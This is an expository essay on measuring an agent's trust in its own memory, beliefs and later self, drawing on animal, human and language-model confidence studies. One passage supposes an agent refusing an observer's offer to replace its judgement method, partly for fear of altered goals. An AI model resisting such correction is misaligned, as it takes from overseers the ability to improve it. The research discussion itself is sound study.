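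*Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports that the monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose than on tests they had to take. Without the forced tests, an observer couldn't tell whether a high score came from good choices or easy pictures. Suppose a monkey remembers 60% of the pictures and guesses among four options for the rest. On forced tests it will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. On tests it chooses, it will also be right 70% of the time if it declines at random, but 100% of the time if it declines exactly when it has forgotten.

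The monkeys chose before seeing the test, so they had no answer to assess yet. Their choices are therefore evidence that they trusted a process, in this case their memory of one picture. This trust is very narrow, and a monkey could have it without any opinion about its memory in general.

A monkey could also decline a test without checking its memory. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, an arctic fox study that describes the earlier work, reports that Hampton's monkeys became less accurate after longer delays and declined more tests then. They could have learned to decline after long delays. That rule wouldn't make them more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones after the same delay, so an observer has to compare tests with equal delays. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, monkeys in later experiments also tended to decline when they had been given no picture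 to remember.

What an observer can conclude also depends on when the animal is offered the option to avoid a test. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed monkeys five pictures in sequence and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys found this harder when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they avoided more of those tests. But the option to avoid the test appeared at the same time as the two pictures, so a monkey might have chosen it because neither picture attracted it strongly, without assessing its memory.

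How often a monkey declines a test also depends on the rewards. If the safe food is worth half as much to it as the favourite one, it should decline whenever it thinks it has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the two foods are almost equally good, it should decline nearly every test, however well it remembers. We can therefore learn little about how much monkeys trust their memory from their overall rate of declining, and more from how the tests they take differ from those they decline.

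### Paying for a second check

An observer can also check how much the agent would pay the inspector, who can say for certain whether a valve is safe. As we saw, an agent that stands by its credence of 0.9 would pay up to 4 for her answer, and one whose working credence is 0.7 would pay up to 7.

Those prices apply when a loss of 40 counts as exactly 40. If losses count double, opening the valve at a credence of 0.9 is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1. After paying a fee of f, the agent gains 10 − f if the valve is safe and loses f if it isn't, which is worth 0.9(10 − f) − 0.1 × 2f = 9 − 1.1f. This is more than 1 as long as f is below about 7.3, so the agent should pay up to that much. An agent that fully stands by its 0.9 would then pay more than one that has lowered it to 0.7.

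A better sign is how the price the agent would pay for an inspector changes after a check. Suppose an independent gauge, right 90% of the time, agrees that the valve is safe. An agent that was 90% confident should now be almost 99% confident. For an agent without loss aversion, the inspector is then worth only 40 × 0.012, or about 0.5. If the agent would still pay 4, the check hasn't reassured it.

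Repeated checking can make people trust their memory less. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers turn the rings of an on-screen gas stove on and off and then check them. One group did this 20 times, while a comparison group spent the same period checking light bulbs. Both groups then recalled their last check of the stove with about the same accuracy, but those who had checked it repeatedly found the memory less vivid and detailed, and trusted it less.

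Van den Hout and Kindt suggested that repetition makes checking familiar, so people notice less of what each check looks and feels like, and then distrust the memory because it is dim. An observer who sees someone go back to the stove for the twentieth time can therefore mistake distrust that the checking produced for the cause of the checking. The observer may also produce distrust by letting people check as often as they like.

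The experiment tested trust in memory, which is part of the process behind beliefs, and people who lost that trust were about as accurate as those who kept it. The stove was on a screen, but Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault found a similar loss of confidence with a real kitchen stove in 2006. The accuracy measure is a more serious concern, because asking people to recall which rings they checked is a fairly coarse test and could miss a small decline. The volunteers were also healthy, so the result doesn't establish that compulsive checking begins this way.

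### An offer to be bound or changed

None of these tests shows whether the agent would interfere with its later self. To find out, the observer can offer tonight's agent a lock for the control panel and see whether it accepts.

In the earlier case, tomorrow's credence that the valve is safe will be either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chances, and q is tonight's credence that the valve is safe, supposing that tomorrow's will be 0.9. The agent had a reason to lock the valve shut only if q was below 0.8, so an observer who sees it refuse can infer only that q was at least 0.8.

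She can learn more by varying L, the loss from opening an unsafe valve. Opening is worthwhile only when the chance of safety is above L/(10 + L), which is 0.875 for a loss of 70 and about 0.889 for a loss of 80. An agent that refuses a free lock at 70 but accepts it at 80 therefore has a q between 0.875 and about 0.889. At a loss above 90, tomorrow's self would leave the valve shut even at a credence of 0.9, so the lock would make no difference.

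If trusting a later self means having no preference for modifying it, an observer can also test for trust by charging a small price for the lock. An indifferent agent might accept a free lock, but it won't pay for one.

An agent can accept a lock on its later actions for reasons other than distrust of its later self. It may expect a predictor to reward the commitment, as in Newcomb's problem, or want to reassure someone else. An agent that does distrust its later self can still refuse the lock because it values its freedom, doubts that the lock will work, or doesn't trust the person offering it.

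In *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) let students set their own deadlines for three papers. Students would lose marks for a late paper and gain nothing for an early one, so a student who fully trusted herself to plan could set every deadline for the last day. Most set earlier ones. This looks like distrust of their later actions rather than their later beliefs, since a student may expect to know in May that the paper is due and still not write it. But some students may only have wanted to look diligent.

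An agent's response to an offer to change it is harder to interpret. Suppose the observer offers to replace the agent's way of judging valves with one she has tested and found more accurate. The agent may refuse because it judges her evidence by its present method, or because it accepts the evidence but fears that the replacement will alter what it wants. She can reduce that fear by offering to replace only the routine that reads the gauge. But that would test only the agent's trust in the routine, which it might give up gladly while trusting the rest of its judgement.

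### Confidence that doesn't reach the hands

These tests work best when an agent's confidence governs its actions. In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi and colleagues (2017) found that confidence may govern actions less in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder.

Participants moved a bucket around a circle to catch particles that flew out from the centre, and rated how confident they were of catching the next one. The particles landed near one point for a while, then shifted to another without warning. After a small miss, it is best to leave the bucket roughly where it is, because the miss is probably chance. After a large miss, it makes sense to move it a long way.

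The patients moved the bucket too much after small misses, as if each one showed that the target had shifted. But their confidence ratings followed the evidence much as other people's did. They seemed to know roughly how reliable their estimate was, but not to use that knowledge when deciding how far to move. The link between confidence and action was weaker in patients with more severe symptoms.

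An observer who watched only the bucket would conclude that the patients didn't trust their beliefs, but the ratings alone would show nothing unusual. The finding may not be specific to the disorder. Seow and Gillan (2020) gave the task to 437 people online and found a weaker link between confidence and action in those who reported more obsessive-compulsive symptoms, and in those with several other kinds of symptom. A general tendency towards compulsivity explained the pattern. People with more of this tendency also had inflated confidence and used evidence less well to update it, so in some people the ratings themselves may be inaccurate.

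### Language models

An observer can test language models, the programs behind chatbots, in ways that would be impossible with people. She can record a model's confidence in an answer, then ask again without the model remembering the first time.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) examines how models respond to disagreement. The main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then saw the question again, sometimes with advice from another model and a claimed accuracy rate for that model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer.

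It also gave too much weight to disagreement. When the model couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice shifted its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' theorem. For example, if an agent is 90% confident and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees, the agent's confidence should fall to about 79%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to about 63%. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too. The same model can therefore look stubborn when it sees its first answer and easily swayed when it doesn't.

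In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) gave models a version of the declining test. A model could answer each question or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. He tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 without its reasoning mode. Many were more likely to pass on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. But after he allowed for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between passing and earlier wrong answers was never above 0.3.

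Relying on those signs can look like self-knowledge, and models sometimes misread them. Several passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at these. Some models hardly ever passed, even when the teammate had a perfect record, which would look like self-trust to an observer who only counted how often they answered.

Bets separated confidence from caution more clearly. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and asked them to estimate their chance of success on each one. The models, which included GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5 and several Claude Sonnet models, were all overconfident, but their decisions to accept or decline contracts were roughly consistent with their estimates. As it experienced failures,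 Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted far fewer contracts, but its stated confidence fell much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. An observer who saw only the refusals would have overestimated how much confidence the model had lost.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result from an experiment that varied the penalty for wrong answers. A right answer scored 1, a wrong one −λ, and abstaining 0, so a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), or about 91% when λ is 10. The models tested, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's stated confidence averaged about 51%, but only 19% of its decisions were the best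 ones given the confidence it stated.

The disagreement may arise partly because models can apply a confidence threshold they are given but fail to derive one from a penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) told models how confident they had to be before answering. GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B all abstained more when the threshold was higher or their confidence was lower. The wording of the instructions also mattered. With the first version, Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. It responded properly only after the researchers rephrased the prompt.

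Kumaran and colleagues also changed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity. They first compared its activity on questions where it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where the preference was weak. Adding the difference while the model considered new questions reduced abstention from 28.2% to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%. This is good evidence that the difference affects whether the model abstains. It is less certain that the difference represents confidence, because they selected the original questions partly by how much the model leaned towards abstaining.

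A model's stated confidence may be closer to trust in its actions than to trust in its beliefs. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked models to answer a question and state their confidence, and later to decide whether to give a user that answer or "I don't know". He tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3 235B, and then four reasoning models. Stated confidence predicted the later decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The probabilities that the first four models gave to the possible answers did not consistently predict one better than the other.

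A simpler explanation is that the models estimate correctness badly and abstain whenever the estimate is low. Stated confidence would then predict abstention well even if it predicted correctness poorly. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probabilities could account for. The remainder barely predicted whether an answer was right, but it still predicted whether the model would abstain.
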